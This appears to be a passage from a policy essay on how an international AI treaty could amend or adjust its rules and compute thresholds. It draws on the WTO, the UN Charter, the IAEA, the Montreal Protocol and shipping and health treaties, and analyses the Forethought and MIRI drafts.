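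The WTO's amendment procedure, in Article X of the founding agreement, is more flexible than its habits. Members first try for at least 90 days to agree by consensus on submitting an amendment to governments for acceptance. If that fails, two thirds of them can submit it. What happens next depends on the provision, as Naidu (2026), in *Reform Proposals on Decision-Making at the WTO*, sets out:

- Changes to the decision-making rules, the amendment rules and a few basic trade principles take effect only when every member has accepted them.
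- Most other changes to members' rights and duties take effect when two thirds accept, but bind only the members that accept. Three quarters of the members can decide that a government which refuses must leave or get permission to stay.
- Changes that do not affect rights and duties bind everyone once two thirds accept.

No amendment to the trade rules that needs every member's acceptance has ever taken effect. Three other amendments have taken effect since 1995, each after two thirds of the members accepted it. One makes it easier to export cheap generic medicines to poor countries that cannot make their own. Members adopted it in December 2005, and it took effect in January 2017, more than 11 years later, though a temporary waiver allowed such exports in the meantime. An amendment on customs procedures took a little over two years from its adoption in 2014, and one on fishing subsidies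 took just over three years from its adoption in 2022.

The customs amendment also shows how a holdout can win concessions. In 2013 all the members, including India, agreed on the new customs rules and on a separate deal about public food stocks. In 2014 India blocked the final step on the customs rules. According to Wolfe and Ungphakorn, India used its veto to win better terms on food stocks from the other members, though it had no objection to the customs text itself. In 2024, at a conference in Abu Dhabi, India tried something similar by blocking a plan for future farm talks, but it won nothing.

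The United States has used the same power to disable the WTO's appeals body. WTO members appoint the body's judges by consensus, and the United States has blocked consensus on new judges more than 80 times. The body could no longer hear cases after December 2019, although 130 members were asking for appointments to resume. An AI agreement that needed unanimity to appoint its inspectors or its Director-General could fail in the same way, even if no one changed its main text.

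By 2026 many WTO members wanted to limit the veto, particularly over agreements that some members negotiate and then want to add to the WTO's rulebook. Argentina proposed that a member which objects have to cite a vital national interest in writing and prove its case. Australia suggested a lighter test for procedural decisions, under which one isolated objection might not be enough to block them. Switzerland suggested in an informal paper that members agree not to block decisions that don't affect their interests or create duties for them. India, the African Group and several other groups of developing countries defended the existing rule.

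Every member would have to accept a change to the text of that rule, so the members who most want to keep their veto can use it to block the change. Three quarters of the members may adopt a binding interpretation of the agreement, but not to get around the amendment rules. Members can still change their practice, such as by using more mediation, or make agreements outside the WTO. Naidu notes that 66 members have made an outside agreement on digital trade, after the WTO twice failed to reach consensus on adopting it.

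### Whom does a veto protect?

African, Caribbean and Pacific countries argue that consensus gives every WTO member an equal say, whatever its power. Under a two-thirds rule, a poor country with few allies could lose every vote that mattered to it, whereas a veto forces richer countries to listen. If the parties to an AI treaty wanted to double annual contributions or close small data centres, a small country's veto might be its only protection.

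Wolfe and Ungphakorn call this view naïve, because powerful countries can pressure weak ones into dropping their objections. India or the United States can block a WTO decision alone, but small countries usually have to combine into groups. A small state that imports all its AI chips might never dare to use its veto. Consensus can also work directly against poor countries. During the COVID-19 pandemic, academics and activists urged WTO members to approve a waiver of patent rules by a three-quarters vote, so that rich countries could not block access to vaccines.

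Reforms that make objecting harder have the same difficulty. Having to explain a veto in public might embarrass a small country, but Wolfe and Ungphakorn doubt it would deter India or the United States. A rule that counts silence as consent also favours governments with enough staff to read every proposal. An AI treaty with such a rule could require the agency to get each government to confirm receipt before the 90 days began, and to pay for independent advice to small delegations.

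The better solution is to give parties vetoes only over the decisions where they most need protection. A unanimity rule could cover changes that take away a party's vote, increase its payments or remove its right to leave. It makes much less sense for a new reporting duty or type of inspection, where one party's refusal would leave all the others exposed to a danger they joined the treaty to avoid. Drafters who still wanted a veto over weakening the safety rules could copy the effect of the Vienna Convention's default, under which one state can insist on the existing limit but cannot stop the others from adopting a stricter one.

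## What happens when a supermajority can amend for everyone?

If the 40 parties to the training-run treaty had agreed that two thirds of them could amend it for everyone, 27 parties could lower the compute threshold and the other 13 would have to apply the new limit too. The treaty would never split into two versions. Fourteen parties would be a blocking minority, the smallest group whose refusal stops a decision. The 13 outvoted parties may reasonably ask why they must follow a limit they voted against.

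### Agreeing in advance

The usual justification for binding outvoted states is that they accepted the amendment clause when they ratified the treaty, much as people who join a club accept that the members will set the fees by vote. This is consent in Simmons's strict sense, because each state has authorised others to act.

An authorisation would be of little use if it covered only predictable decisions, but it still has limits. A patient who agrees to an operation allows the surgeon to deal with unexpected bleeding, but not to remove a healthy kidney for somebody else. If a new training method makes runs of 10²³ FLOP dangerous, lowering the threshold to that level is the kind of change the amendment clause was meant for, even if no one foresaw the method. If two thirds of the parties voted for the inspectorate to take over all data centres and distribute their income, a dissenting state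 could fairly say that it never agreed to anything like that. If the wording of the clause allows both amendments, the state has the same legal duty in each case, but its earlier consent is a much weaker moral reason to accept the second.

Some cases fall in between, such as a ban on publishing training methods, which would serve the treaty's original purpose but restrict academics whom the treaty had not covered. A sensible test is whether a government that understood the purpose when it joined should have expected this kind of burden.

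Drafters can limit which amendments parties consent to in advance. The constitution of the International Refugee Organization, created after the Second World War, let two thirds of the members amend it for everyone. But in the copy held by the National Library of New Zealand, amendments involving new obligations bound only the members that accepted them. In an AI treaty, this exception would protect dissenters too much, because lowering a compute threshold creates new obligations. The 13 outvoted parties could keep the old threshold, so the treaty would still split between two thresholds.

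Another protection is a right to leave. The UN Charter has no withdrawal clause, but delegates at San Francisco adopted a statement that a member need not stay if an amendment changed its rights and duties and it could not accept the change. If a state could leave but stays, that is some evidence that it accepts the amendment. The evidence is weaker the more the state would lose by leaving, as with Hume's man on the ship. If leaving would cut off a country's supply of AI chips, staying is very weak evidence that it accepts the amendment.

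### The UN Charter's two-thirds rule

Under Article 108 of the United Nations Charter, an amendment needs the votes of two thirds of the members of the General Assembly. Two thirds of the UN's members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, must then ratify it. It takes effect for every member, including those that did not ratify it. With 193 members, each stage requires 129 of them, and an absence counts the same as a refusal. Any 65 members, or any one permanent member, can therefore block an amendment. The other 188 members agreed in advance that a two-thirds majority could overrule them.

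UN members have adopted Charter amendments only three times, in 1963, 1965 and 1971. All changed the size of a UN body or the number of votes needed for a decision. The 1963 amendments enlarged the Security Council from 11 members to 15 and the Economic and Social Council from 18 to 27. Ryan (2026) recounts in *Reviewing the UN Charter* that France and the Soviet Union voted against them, and that Britain and the United States abstained. All five permanent members later ratified them. The United States was the last to do so, on 31 August 1965, and the amendments took effect the same day (United Nations, *Amendments to Articles 23, 27 and 61 of the Charter*).

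South Africa does not appear on that list of ratifications, but the enlarged Council had the same authority over it as over every other member. In 1977 the Council imposed an arms embargo on South Africa.

The 1965 amendment raised the number of Security Council votes needed to call a review conference from seven to nine, to match the Council's new size. The 1971 amendment doubled the Economic and Social Council to 54 members and took effect on 24 September 1973, according to the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109*. The Charter has not changed since. It is easier to get states to add seats than to give up a privilege. Ryan thinks the arrival of many newly independent members changed the great powers' calculations in the 1960s, but notes that the enlargement left the great powers' veto untouched.

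### The review conference that never met

Smaller countries disliked the veto in 1945, and a promise to review the Charter helped win them over. Truthdig's *Momentum, Finally, To Change the UN Charter* (2026) quotes John Foster Dulles, then an American delegate, as saying that this promise had made it possible to secure acceptance of the Charter at San Francisco. The promise became Article 109, which lets two thirds of the General Assembly and any nine members of the Security Council call a review conference without a veto. Each country has one vote at the conference.

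For the General Assembly's tenth session, in 1955, the threshold to call a conference was lower: a simple majority of the Assembly and any seven Council members. The US State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs* expected outright opposition only from the Soviet bloc, but noted doubts among Commonwealth, West European, Scandinavian and "neutralist" members. The Assembly decided that a conference would take place "at an appropriate time". The Security Council agreed on 16 December in *Security Council resolution 110 (1955)*, by nine votes to one with one abstention, but 71 years later the conference has still not been held.

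Interest has revived recently. In November 2024, the leaders of Brazil, India and South Africa called for a review conference, and in September 2026 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told the General Assembly that members should review the Charter. All five permanent members would still have to ratify any change a conference recommended. Ryan argues that a conference would be worthwhile even so, because it could adopt declarations and interpretations without ratification and would make the five explain themselves in public.

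The drafters of an AI treaty may offer a similar promise to countries that dislike the founders' privileges. The promise would be more useful with a deadline and a consequence for missing it. For example, the founders' extra votes could lapse after ten years unless two thirds of the parties renewed them.

### The IAEA lets dissenters leave

The IAEA Statute gives no country a veto over amendments. Under Article XVIII, two thirds of the members present and voting at the General Conference must approve a change, after considering the views of the Board of Governors. Two thirds of all members must then accept it through their own constitutional procedures. Once accepted, the amendment binds every member, but a member unwilling to accept it may withdraw by written notice. A departing member must still meet its commitments under existing project agreements and pay its share of the budget for the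 year it withdraws.

The same paragraph allows any member to leave for any reason once five years have passed since the Statute took effect in 1957, so dissenters have not needed this exit right since 1962. But the right mattered to the US Senate, which approved the Statute on the understanding that the United States would leave if an amendment took effect after the Senate had formally rejected it. A law passed in August 1957, included in Justia's *2019 US Code* (2019), provides for an orderly end to American participation.

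Members have used Article XVIII several times to enlarge the Board of Governors, which has had 35 seats since 1989. In 1999 the General Conference approved eight more seats, but that amendment is still not in force. IAEA's *Amendment to Article VI of the Statute* (2025) records 68 of the 120 acceptances needed. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to article VI, paragraph A, of the Statute* adds Niger in December 2025 and Senegal in April 2026, which makes 70. The United States, Russia, China and India are not on the list.

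Only ten of those 70 acceptances have come since the start of 2015. At that pace, the remaining 50 would take more than half a century. There is little sign that most of the remaining members oppose the amendment, and the General Conference keeps encouraging them to accept it. But a parliament has little reason to spend time on eight seats that its country may never occupy. The target was also lower in 1999, when the Agency had about 130 members and fewer than 90 acceptances would have been enough. Each new member that does not accept the amendment makes two-thirds harder to reach.

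Even 120 acceptances would not be enough for the amendment to take effect. VCDNP, a disarmament research centre in Vienna, explains that members must also approve a list assigning every country to a region, by 90% of those present and voting in both the Board and the General Conference. If all 35 Board members voted, four of them could defeat the list. A two-thirds rule therefore makes a treaty much less flexible than it seems to if governments can block a change by doing nothing, or if the amendment itself sets a condition that requires near-unanimity.

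### Two thirds of what?

The UN and the IAEA count countries toward the supermajority needed for an amendment, whereas Forethought's draft treaty for an AGI project with nine founders counts shares. The United States would hold 52 of 100 shares, the other eight founders would hold 15 between them, and countries in good standing would hold 10. Later investors could buy the remaining 23 in stages. Companies could buy shares but not vote. An amendment would need two thirds of the vote share, but the draft does not specify how to count shares that nobody has bought or whose owners cannot vote.

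If all 100 shares count, an amendment needs 66.7 of them. The United States can block any proposal but needs 14.7 more shares to pass one.

If only issued voting shares count, the United States can amend the treaty alone at the start. Before any of the 23 shares are sold, it holds 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%. The ten shares for countries in good standing may not carry votes either, because Forethought lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership. In that case the United States would start with 52 of 67 voting shares, or 77.6%.

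The main text of Forethought's proposal would prevent this by also requiring two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to major decisions. The draft treaty in the appendix lists amendments among the major decisions but omits this requirement, and a lawyer would start with the treaty text.

The table shows who could stop an amendment that the United States wanted. It assumes that the other eight founders hold equal shares and that countries in good standing can vote.

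| How the votes are counted | US share | Can the US amend alone? | Groups that could block the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 shares, with 23 unsold | 52% | No | Six other founders, or one other founder and all countries in good standing |
| Issued voting shares only, with 23 unsold | 67.5% | Yes | None |
| Either method, once countries have bought all 23 | 52% | No | Later buyers with six other founders, or later buyers with one other founder and all countries in good standing |
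| Any of the above, plus six of nine founders | Unchanged | No | Any four founders, as well as the groups above |

Under the second method, the United States would lose its power to amend alone once other countries had bought more than one of the 23 shares. Sales to companies would make no difference, because companies cannot vote. The timing of sales is not on the draft's list of major decisions, so the United States might be able to control it with its ordinary majority. Even if the United States could amend alone only briefly, its first amendment could make its control permanent.

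The third row has a different problem, because the nine founders hold 67 shares, a third of a share more than they need to amend the treaty. If all nine agreed, they could amend it over the objections of every other member, however many countries had joined. The founders' condition does not protect those other members.

Drafters could fix much of this by requiring both two thirds of all 100 shares and the agreement of six founders. They would still have to decide how to treat shares that companies buy, which would count towards the total but could never support an amendment.

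*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (Forethought, 2025) explains that when the satellite organisation Intelsat began in 1964, the United States had 60.1% of the votes, and important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%. For some decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so if all three sided with the United States, the European members could delay these decisions but not block them.

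Intelsat's first agreement was explicitly temporary, and the permanent one, which took effect in 1973, capped the American share at 40%. Forethought copies this two-stage approach too, with permanent arrangements due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But communications satellites did not give the United States the power to ignore its partners. If an AGI project came to govern the world, the other members could have very little to bargain with when the agreement was renegotiated.

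### Is there a reason for two thirds?

Drafters usually choose two thirds out of habit, but a mathematical argument supports a threshold close to it. Under simple majority rule, parties could keep amending a treaty forever. Suppose three equal blocs are choosing between packages of rules X, Y and Z. From best to worst, the first bloc ranks them X, Y, Z; the second Y, Z, X; and the third Z, X, Y. A majority would replace Y with X, then X with Z, then Z with Y, and then start again.

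The economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff showed in *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988) when a higher threshold prevents this. Imagine each possible treaty as a point on a map, with the compute threshold on one axis and the intrusiveness of inspections on the other. Caplin and Nalebuff assumed that each voter has a favourite point and prefers whichever proposal is closer to it. They also assumed that the favourite points are spread smoothly, with no separate camps. (Formally, their density is concave.)

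If someone proposes a rival to the average of all the favourite points, a straight line halfway between the two separates the voters who prefer the rival from those who prefer the average. By a theorem from geometry, the side containing the average has at least 1/e of the voters, or about 36.8%, however many issues are on the map. The rival can therefore win at most 63.2%, so no proposal can defeat the average if a change needs 64%.

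Two thirds is just above the theorem's 64% threshold, but the theorem's assumptions suit an electorate of millions better than a few dozen governments that vote in blocs. In the example of X, Y and Z, each winning majority is exactly two thirds, so a two-thirds rule would not stop the cycle. Forethought's voters fit the assumptions even less well, because 52 of the 100 shares are at a single point on the map, the position of the United States. The theorem also covers only stability. A treaty at the average could still be unfair, or too weak to prevent a disaster.

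### Would the rule survive a vote on itself?

Parties can also vote to change the voting rules. Salvador Barberà and Matthew Jackson studied this in *Choosing How to Choose* (2004). In their model, voters repeatedly choose between the status quo and a change. Some voters support change more often than others, so they disagree about how many votes a change should need. Barberà and Jackson called a voting rule self-stable if no alternative rule could win the votes it requires to replace it.

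Suppose 21 parties decide everything, including changes to the voting rule, with 11 votes. Fourteen cautious parties would rather require 18 votes, and the other seven are happy with 11. The 14 can end majority rule by voting to raise the requirement to 18. The seven cannot then lower it on their own, because that would take 18 votes. If changing the voting rule had needed 15 votes from the start, the 14 would have failed and ordinary decisions would still need 11.

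Barberà and Jackson proved that for some groups, no voting rule is self-stable if it is used both for ordinary decisions and for changing the rule itself. Every group has a self-stable combination if it can use a different rule for each. This is a good argument for separating the two, as Forethought does by requiring a simple majority for ordinary decisions and two thirds for amendments. But the separation achieves nothing if one country starts with enough votes to meet both requirements.

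Self-stability also does not prove that an amendment rule is legitimate. Article 108 of the UN Charter is extremely stable because each permanent member can veto the loss of its own veto.

Barberà and Jackson assumed that a rule can lawfully change itself. The Danish jurist Alf Ross questioned this in a 1969 article, *On Self-Reference and a Puzzle in Constitutional Law*. Article 88 of the Danish constitution sets out how to amend the constitution. Suppose the Danes use Article 88 to replace Article 88 with a different procedure. The new procedure gets its validity from the old one but also contradicts it, since the two set different requirements for a valid amendment. Ross thought a valid argument cannot have a conclusion that contradicts one of its premises.

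Ross's solution was to assume a more basic rule that nobody can amend. Under this rule, people must obey the authority set up by Article 88 until that authority names a successor, then obey the successor, and so on. In 1964, Hart had given a simpler answer to an earlier version of the puzzle, arguing that the old and new procedures do not conflict because they apply at different times.

In practice, countries change their amendment rules without much trouble. Before 1953, amending the Danish constitution required the support of 45% of the whole electorate in a referendum. The 1953 constitution won the support of just under 46% and lowered the requirement to 40%. Danes accepted the result, which is what matters most on Hart's view of law.

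Treaty drafters also need to guard against a supermajority removing a protection in two steps. Suppose two thirds of the parties can amend most articles, but ending the right to withdraw requires unanimity. If two thirds can amend the article that requires unanimity, they can delete it first and then abolish the right to withdraw. The unanimity requirement protects that right only if changing the requirement also takes unanimity.

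### How many votes should each party have?

A two-thirds majority of countries can represent a small minority of the world's people. The 129 least populous UN members, enough to adopt an amendment in the General Assembly, have about 8% of the world's population. The 65 least populous, enough to block one, have about 1%. Forethought objects that under equal voting, around 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. The objection holds even though the number of such countries among UN members is closer to 60.

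Equal votes are easier to justify when an amendment imposes duties on states themselves. Each state has to change its own laws and keep its commitments, and a small country has no other way to stop large ones from writing its obligations. Equal votes also avoid arguments about whose population or money counts.

Allocating votes by population treats people equally, at least in principle. But India and China, with about 35% of the world's people, could together block any two-thirds decision, while the United States would have about 4% of the votes and seems unlikely to accept that. Unelected governments would also cast votes on behalf of their whole populations. Forethought adds that AI might make it possible to create new people, biological or digital, very quickly, so a country could gain votes by growing faster than the others. It would therefore fix each country's votes in advance, but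 concedes that fixed votes could end up badly out of proportion to population.

Basing votes on contributions gives the countries that fund an institution a say in how it spends their money. The International Monetary Fund works roughly this way, though its votes depend mainly on the size of each economy. Amendments need 85% of the votes, so any group with more than 15% can block them, and the United States is the only country that can block them alone. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a rough survey that relies partly on conversations with language models, reports that developing countries complain of being underrepresented there. It also lists lower compliance as a weakness of weighted voting.

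A deeper problem with paying for votes is that an AI agreement affects people who have invested nothing. Shareholders may choose what a factory makes, but their investment gives them no right to decide how much smoke the neighbours breathe. The defence of the American 52%, like that of the nine founders, is about feasibility. A footnote to Forethought's *My favourite version of an international AGI project* defends the share by assuming that the project needs the United States and that the United States would not accept less influence. Even if both assumptions are true, they give the United States no right to amend the terms for everyone else.

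In *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, Posner and Sykes (2014) find all the major voting systems unsatisfactory, and blame the difficulty of designing voting rules more than the selfishness of great powers. They suggest quadratic voting, in which a member buys votes on an issue at a price equal to the square of the number it wants. One vote costs one unit and ten votes cost 100, so members pay heavily to dominate a decision and spend most on the issues that matter most to them. Posner and Sykes concede that the method may be too new and unusual for governments to adopt. If members paid with real money, it would also favour rich countries, though giving each member an equal budget of voting credits could avoid that.

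A more familiar solution is to require two majorities at once. Most laws in the Council of the European Union need the support of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. An AI treaty could likewise require amendments that add new duties to have the support of two thirds of the parties, representing more than half of all the parties' combined population. Neither a group of small countries nor a few populous ones could then impose a limit on the rest. Each extra condition makes amendments easier to block, so a treaty that also gave the United States and China vetoes would need to confine those vetoes to a short list of decisions, such as limits on the two countries' own training runs.

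## How can technical limits change without amending the whole agreement?

The IAEA's members have tried for 27 years, without success, to add eight seats to its board by amendment. A compute threshold could need changing every few months, so drafters often allow such figures to be changed by technical adjustment. This is faster than amendment but usually gives each government less control over changes, even those that burden it heavily.

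### Why a compute threshold goes out of date

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. To estimate how fast this happens, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one capability scale, using their scores on 38 tests. They assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training computation F:

C = k log F + b

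Here k measures how much extra computation helps, and b measures the quality of the training methods. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within a family share the same methods, and got an average of 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. To keep C constant, log F must then fall by 0.297 ÷ 0.168, or about 1.77, each year, which means F falls by a factor of about six.

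At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁷ FLOP today would take 10²⁷ ÷ 6³, or about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, in three years. But the estimate is very uncertain. Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year, mostly because the three families imply different values of k. The table also includes the slower threefold rate that Scher and colleagues cite.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Computation needed after one year (FLOP) | After three years (FLOP) |
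|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁷ | 10²⁷ |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ |
| 50 times | 2 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²¹ |

Drafters could write a schedule of yearly cuts into the treaty, but they would have to guess how large the cuts should be, so somebody needs the power to correct them later.

Fixed compute thresholds already risk missing capable models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less, according to figures from its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*). California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said could miss some capable models if used alone. Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, although it expects this to affect Anthropic more than most of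 its rivals (IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*).

The parties may also need to change what they measure. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed "evolving limits" on AI, based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that perplexity is measured after the first stage of training, so it ignores the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored lower on a capability index (137 against 149), according to IT之家. A limit based on perplexity could therefore have stopped the weaker model and allowed the stronger one.

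Under MIRI's website draft, a conference would review the treaty every three years. If training became six times more efficient each year, a developer could match a model trained at MIRI's 10²⁴-FLOP ceiling with an unmonitored 10²²-FLOP run after about two years and seven months, five months before the first conference. MIRI would also restrict research into better training methods, which should slow these gains, but nobody knows by how much. The treaty would therefore need a way to change its limits between conferences.

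### Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol

Governments have managed a similar problem with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) distinguishes adjustments from amendments. Under Articles 2(9) and 6, an adjustment has five steps:

1. The parties assess the existing limits at least every four years, with help from expert panels.
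2. The secretariat circulates any proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that will consider it.
3. The parties try to reach consensus.
4. If they fail, they can adopt the adjustment by two thirds of those present and voting. This must include a majority of the developing countries covered by Article 5 and a majority of the other parties.
5. The adjustment binds every party, normally six months after the depositary circulates the decision. Nobody has to ratify it.

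An adjustment can change a single percentage. In 1995 the parties tightened a limit on hydrochlorofluorocarbons by replacing the words "Three point one" with "Two point eight" (UNEP, *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*).

Adding a chemical to the controlled list requires an amendment, which binds only the parties that ratify it. The September 1997 meeting in Montreal adopted both an amendment and adjustments. The adjustments entered into force less than nine months later, on 4 June 1998, according to UNEP's *Adjustments agreed in 1997 in Montreal at the Ninth Meeting* (1997). The amendment took more than two years to enter into force.

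Some adjustments have been much larger. The original protocol required rich countries to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the late 1990s. Through adjustments in 1990 and 1992, the parties replaced this with a ban from 1996, except for essential uses. The ban went far beyond what governments had ratified, but it shouldn't have surprised them, because eliminating these chemicals was the ultimate objective stated in the preamble.

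The voting rule originally also required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the parties' total consumption of the chemicals, so the biggest users could together block an adjustment. An amendment reproduced by UNEP replaced this condition with the double majority, which gave developing countries a veto as a group. The parties have so far agreed on every adjustment by consensus, but each group negotiates knowing that the other cannot outvote it.

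The text published by the Government of Canada shows that the parties also used an amendment to extend their power of adjustment to global warming potentials, which measure how strongly a gas warms the climate. Requiring the slower amendment procedure for this step prevents a majority from using its limited power of adjustment to expand that power.

An AI treaty could require two majorities to change a technical limit, one among the states that host leading developers and one among the rest. If five of the 40 parties were host states, any three of them could block a proposal to lower a threshold, but no single one could. If only the United States and China counted as hosts, each would have a veto, because a majority of two requires both.

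The Montreal timetable would be slow for AI. Six months' notice and a six-month wait add up to a year, so with sixfold annual gains, a threshold that was right when proposed would be six times too high when it took effect. The parties to an AI treaty could shorten both periods, but governments would then have less time to study a proposal.

### Shipping rules that take effect unless enough governments object

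Tacit acceptance makes a change binding on a party unless that party objects by a deadline. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, switched to this method after its older procedure failed. Between 1966 and 1973, governments adopted six sets of amendments to the 1960 convention on safety at sea. According to IMO's *Conventions*, none received enough acceptances to take effect, so governments had to put the changes into a new convention in 1974.

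The 1974 International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea has a separate procedure for changing most of its technical annexes. Governments adopt a change, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) sends it to all parties. They normally have two years to object, though the IMO's safety committee can shorten this to one. The change fails if more than a third of the governments object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage. Amendments now generally take effect within 18 to 24 months.

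Based on the earlier estimate of national shares, if an AI treaty replaced tonnage with computing power, the United States could block any change alone, while China would need allies.

Tacit acceptance is closer to real consent than most other cases in which silence is treated as consent. Each government knows about the proposal and the deadline and can object by letter, which meets most of Simmons's conditions. But like MIRI's 90-day rule, tacit acceptance favours governments with enough staff to study each proposal.

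A government that objects to a shipping rule can usually opt out of it, even if the rule takes effect for the others. *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions* reproduces a clause under which governments "which do not accept an amendment are not bound by that amendment". This does limited damage in shipping because shipowners need access to foreign ports, which gives them a commercial reason to meet common standards. A data centre needs no such access, so if the state where it stands objects to a lower training limit, it can keep running under the old one.

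### The American opt-out from the health regulations

The World Health Organization (WHO) uses a similar procedure for its International Health Regulations, which require countries to report outbreaks that might spread abroad. The WHO's constitution lets its assembly of member states adopt regulations on a few subjects. These regulations bind every member that does not reject them or enter a reservation by the deadline.

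On 1 June 2024 the World Health Assembly adopted amendments to the International Health Regulations by consensus. They created a new alert level, the "pandemic emergency", and a committee to help countries carry out the rules. The WHO notified governments on 19 September, and most had ten months to object. The United States rejected the amendments on 18 July 2025, the day before the deadline, citing vague wording and a threat to its sovereignty. It had already announced that it was leaving the WHO, but said the amendments would still have bound it if it hadn't objected. The amendments took effect for most other countries in September 2025.

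In 2022 the assembly used the same procedure to cut the time for rejecting later amendments from 18 months to ten. Iran, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Slovakia rejected that change, so they still had 18 months to consider the 2024 amendments. An opt-out can therefore leave the parties with different procedures as well as different rules.

Opt-outs ensure that countries are bound only by changes they accept. Their drawbacks may be tolerable for the health regulations, because a country that rejects the new alert still has to report outbreaks under the older rules. But a country that rejects a lower training limit can continue the runs that worry its neighbours. An AI treaty could safely allow opt-outs from a reporting format. For a training limit, drafters could copy another part of the 1974 shipping convention, which lets a government delay a new rule for up to a year. This would give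 the government time to change its laws without permanently exempting it.

### A framework convention with later protocols

Governments can also sign a general treaty first and add detailed ones, called protocols, as they learn more. An ozone convention of March 1985 set general duties to cooperate but required no cuts in particular chemicals. The Montreal Protocol, added 30 months later, required such cuts.

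The Canadian proposal for a *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would set goals, principles and a process for writing protocols. The first protocol, on public safety and security, would sort AI into four levels of risk. Low-risk AI would need no international rules, higher-risk AI would need a licence, very high-risk AI could exist only in a joint international laboratory, and extreme-risk AI would be prohibited until adequate safeguards existed. A core group of countries could adopt this protocol before other countries did.

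A framework convention can leave each subject to a separate protocol, so governments that disagree about training limits can still cooperate on other subjects. But each protocol is a new treaty that must be ratified separately. The Kyoto Protocol, which followed the 1992 climate framework convention, took more than seven years to enter into force. Even an AI protocol adopted quickly would contain a threshold that soon needed changing, and the framework convention would not keep it up to date. The ozone treaties avoided this problem because their protocol had its own adjustment procedure.

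### The power to change limits in MIRI's draft

MIRI's draft would allow much faster changes than any of these treaties. It would establish an agency with the 15-member Executive Council described earlier and a technical secretariat led by a Director-General. Under *Article III* of If Anyone Builds It, if waiting would create a security risk, the Director-General may immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of the computer clusters that the treaty regulates, and the boundaries of forbidden research.

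Such a change lasts 30 days unless the Council approves it. The Council first tries to reach consensus. If it has not done so after 24 hours, it decides by a majority of the members present and voting. The quorum is ten, so six countries, or fewer if some members abstained, could set a new limit for every party. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats but no veto, so the other parties could impose a lower limit on both the United States and China.

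Article XIV(1) gives the secretariat, with a majority of the Council (six votes), a wider power to change "specific definitions and implementation methods". "Fundamental revisions" to the purposes of the articles, or to the voting procedures, require an amendment, which every party must accept. Neither article specifies who decides whether a change is fundamental, so a state that opposes a change could call it fundamental even if the Council considers it a change to a definition.

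The Council can also use this power to raise a limit. A majority could therefore weaken the treaty much as an amendment would, even though any party can veto such an amendment. A party could object that a limit of 10³⁰ FLOP would defeat the treaty's purpose, but that objection would be harder to make about 10²⁵ FLOP. Drafters could fix this by letting the Council lower a limit by majority but requiring a much larger vote to raise it.

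### A tenfold cut that reaches ordinary research

Suppose the Council lowers the approval threshold for training runs from 10²² to 10²¹ FLOP. Eight AI chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would take about 36 days to reach the old threshold and less than four to reach the new one. Many university researchers who had never needed approval would now have to apply for it.

The draft's wording clearly allows this change, because Article III lists the FLOP thresholds among the things the Council may change, and the purpose of preventing superintelligence stays the same. The change may even preserve the original bargain. If training methods become six times as efficient each year, they become ten times as efficient in about 15 months. A threshold one-tenth as high would then cover models about as capable as those the old one covered at the start.

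But a government could accept all of that and still object that it agreed to supervise a few dozen companies and now has to supervise its universities. The rule applies to different people even though the capability that triggers it has not changed. The objection is stronger if training methods have not improved and the Council has only become more cautious, because the Council has then changed how much risk the treaty tolerates, which is a political choice that computer scientists have no special right to make.

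The procedure for lowering a threshold should therefore depend on both the reason for the cut and whether it affects new groups. If evidence shows that methods have improved, the Council could lower the threshold itself. If the cut also brings in a new group, such as universities, the parties should have to confirm it, perhaps with the Montreal double majority. Until they do, universities could notify the agency of their runs without waiting for permission. The agreement could instead apply the lower threshold only to large developers, as Anthropic recommends for its 10²⁵ FLOP figure. This would exempt universities, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous new method.

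Lowering the limit also stops being useful at some point. On the central estimate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would, in three years, take eight such chips about 17 days. Inspectors can find a large data centre, but they have little chance of finding every group of eight chips. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion from Anthropic's figures and calls them bad news for agreements that depend on checking compute. At that point the parties would need a different kind of control, which the secretariat could not provide by changing the number.

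### Can experts rewrite the agreement through its definitions?

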